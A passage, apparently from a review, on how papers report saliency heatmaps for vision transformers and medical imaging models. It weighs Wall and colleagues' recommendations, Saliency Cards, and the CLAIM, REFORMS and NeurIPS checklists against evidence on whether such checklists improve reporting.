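Wall and colleagues' recommendations come closest to covering what a paper should report about an individual heatmap. They ask authors to name the layer, the representation and the gradient target, and to explain how they handled the [CLS] token, aggregated the result and mapped it back to image space. They also ask authors to match their interpretation to the representation. Reviewers should treat "Grad-CAM on a ViT" as incomplete without these details, and should examine heatmaps especially closely when they are used as evidence of reliability in medicine.

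The recommendations don't cover the checkpoint, colour scale or random seeds. More surprisingly, they don't cover how many maps the authors tried, how they picked the images or whether they ran a control, although the same paper warns that authors may choose the most convincing map. An author could follow every recommendation and still publish only the best of 156 maps.

*Saliency Cards* proposes a card to document each attribution method. Boggust and colleagues reviewed 33 evaluations and 25 papers that propose methods, and derived ten attributes that a card should cover. The attributes include determinism (whether the same input always gives the same map), dependence on user-chosen settings, and how much access to the model the method needs. A card for Integrated Gradients would include a warning about the baseline, which could have prevented the X-ray mistake.

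But a card describes what a method does in general, so it can't identify the settings behind a particular figure. The paper also gives Grad-CAM as an example of a method that requires a CNN, so a single card for "Grad-CAM" would be little help with a ViT. Each of the common ViT versions would need its own card, which authors could then cite in a few words.

Broader checklists cover whole studies. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, has 44 items in the version by Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and others (2024). REFORMS, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), sets reporting standards for any science that uses machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers. In its own checklist, the NeurIPS conference asks authors whether their paper gives the information needed to reproduce its main experimental results. A heatmap that only illustrates the paper arguably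 isn't one of those results, so authors can answer yes without describing it.

Newer frameworks can help judge the quality of explanations. One example is *Evaluating Explainability*, which covers heatmaps and other forms of explanation in medical imaging. But an assessment of a heatmap method applies only to the configuration tested, so a hospital can't rely on it unless the product's developers report which configuration they use.

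A study could score well on a general reporting checklist and still describe its heatmaps badly, because explainability is only a small part of the total. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of software that looks for disease around dental implants, scored its studies with the CLAIM checklist. On average, they met 73% of the items, but only one reported any explainability method, and none had a registration or an accessible protocol. Some of the studies may not have used heatmaps, and so had none to report.

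### Do checklists change what people do?

The best available figures concern whether authors use CLAIM properly. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) summarises an analysis of 118 papers, of which only 12 (10%) provided a completed checklist and another 70 (59%) merely mentioned some kind of adherence. The analysts checked the claims item by item and found that an average of 81% held up, so even a completed checklist can contain errors. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* also distinguishes between naming a relevant guideline and following it.

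These figures don't show whether CLAIM improved papers. Authors who fill in a checklist may already be more careful, and the analysis can't separate that from the effect of the checklist.

Wall and colleagues' coding table for the audit of ViT heatmaps includes 32 papers that appeared at NeurIPS from 2021 on, the period in which the conference has had its checklist. Three of them (9%) explained or adopted a ViT version of Grad-CAM, compared with 15% of the whole collection. The numbers are small, and more of the papers from other venues used heatmaps as a working part of their method, which is associated with better descriptions. This rough comparison gives no sign that a general question about reproducibility leads researchers to describe their heatmaps, though it doesn't show that the checklist did harm.

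*Saliency Cards* reports more encouraging evidence from interviews with nine users, including radiologists, biologists and machine learning researchers. Before seeing the cards, they had tended to choose a method because it was popular or familiar. With the cards, they compared methods on the attributes that mattered for their task. The interviews show that people can use the cards, but not that they would keep using them at work or describe their heatmaps better afterwards.

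A journal or conference could test whether a full specification helps people rebuild heatmaps. It could ask for one in a random half of the submissions with heatmaps, then give the accepted papers to people who haven't seen the code and count how many heatmaps they rebuild from each half.
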